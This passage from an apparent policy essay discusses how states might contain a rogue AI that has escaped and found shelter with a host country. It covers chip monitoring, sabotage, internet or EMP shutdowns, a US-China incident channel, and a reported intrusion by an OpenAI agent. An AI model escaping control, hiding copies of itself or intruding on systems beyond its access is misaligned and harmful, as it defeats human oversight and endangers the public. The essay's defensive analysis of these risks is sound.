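Sabotage could also start a war by mistake. Malware in a cooling system looks much the same whether the attacker wants to stop a rogue AI or prepare an invasion, and possible hosts such as Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities. But a host that denies sheltering anything can hardly negotiate over how other countries may attack it.

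The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, puts more emphasis on inspection. Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban the largest training runs, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they leave the factory. Governments would inspect one another's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do with nuclear sites in the START treaty. A rogue AI would have fewer places to hide, but the small clusters exempt from monitoring could still run a stolen model. Barnett acknowledges that monitoring those might be too difficult, so he would rather stop anyone from training dangerous models.

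Some states would refuse to take part. Barnett thinks the others could manage a small number of holdouts with diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, unless the holdouts already had too many untracked chips. The states most likely to refuse may also be the most dangerous to threaten, and economic pressure has not stopped North Korea's hackers. Since some governments will not open military sites to inspectors, other states might bomb a suspicious building that contained no forbidden AI.

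In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer examined what governments could do about a rogue AI that had spread too far for ordinary measures. According to Barnett and Gruetzemacher's summary, Vermeer considers shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses (which nuclear explosions can produce), and using specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system.

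An internet shutdown would interrupt payments, hospitals and deliveries, and would need the cooperation of companies and governments in many countries. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe, and that losing electricity could threaten equipment that keeps people alive. Barnett points out that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses, so a nuclear explosion high above Russia or one of its neighbours might not disable them. The explosion could also look like the start of a nuclear war. These options might be worth discussing if a system threatened human survival, but they make no sense against one copy in a known building.

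### Washington and Beijing set up a channel

Rivals would be less likely to misread an AI incident as an attack if they had a reliable way to talk. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

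The two governments tried again in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would soon discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol could cover criminals with a stolen model, but it is less clear whether it would cover a system that no person controls.

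In September the American and Chinese leaders agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, but neither quoted passage defines an incident. An investor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

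The channel was still being set up in November, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Bessent said it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That wording might not cover the case most relevant to shelter, a stolen American model running in China. Beijing could say that the model was not Chinese, and Washington might not know that it was there.

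Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Chinese state media reported that Xi had also called for joint efforts to keep AI under human control. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" on the same trip.

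Both governments had promised that the dialogue would meet in November, but it is unclear whether it did. The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Even if the channel worked, governments could share only what they knew. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither American nor Chinese AI companies currently supply the necessary information. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents, and the main federal testing body has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides the work among several agencies. Requiring companies to report a stolen or missing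 model promptly would probably do more to make the channel useful than another summit would.

### Whether fear would bring rivals together

Russia had little to fear from ransomware gangs that spared Russian targets. A rogue AI might harm every country, and both the United States and China have laboratories that could lose control of one. The two governments therefore have more reason to cooperate against a rogue AI than the United States and Russia had against ransomware, as long as both believe the AI threatens them. If it robbed only American companies, China would have little more reason to help than Russia had.

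Even a frightened government might not destroy the model. It could help shut down every running copy but keep the weights to study them, to use the model's skills, or to match a rival that might have kept them too. Nobody could prove that it had kept them. Both countries might then end the emergency with a copy of a dangerous model. That would still be better than leaving the system loose, because both would have reason to guard their copies.

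A government might also be tempted to keep quiet about an accident. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia, an American ally, about its agent's intrusion, and a laboratory would have more to hide from a rival country. China might instead ask for something in return for shutting down a rogue AI. Its delegates in Geneva wanted export controls lifted, and an emergency would be a good time to ask again. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. The same rule seems right for hosts, since a government that received chips for shutting down one rogue AI would have a reason to find another.

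The United States and China would probably cooperate most easily against a host that neither valued, such as a militia in Myanmar, where China has already allowed rebels to drive out scam gangs. If the host were North Korea or Russia, Beijing would have to pressure a partner and would want something from Washington in return. If the host were China itself, the United States could complain and impose sanctions, but any attempt to remove the AI by force would risk war between nuclear powers.
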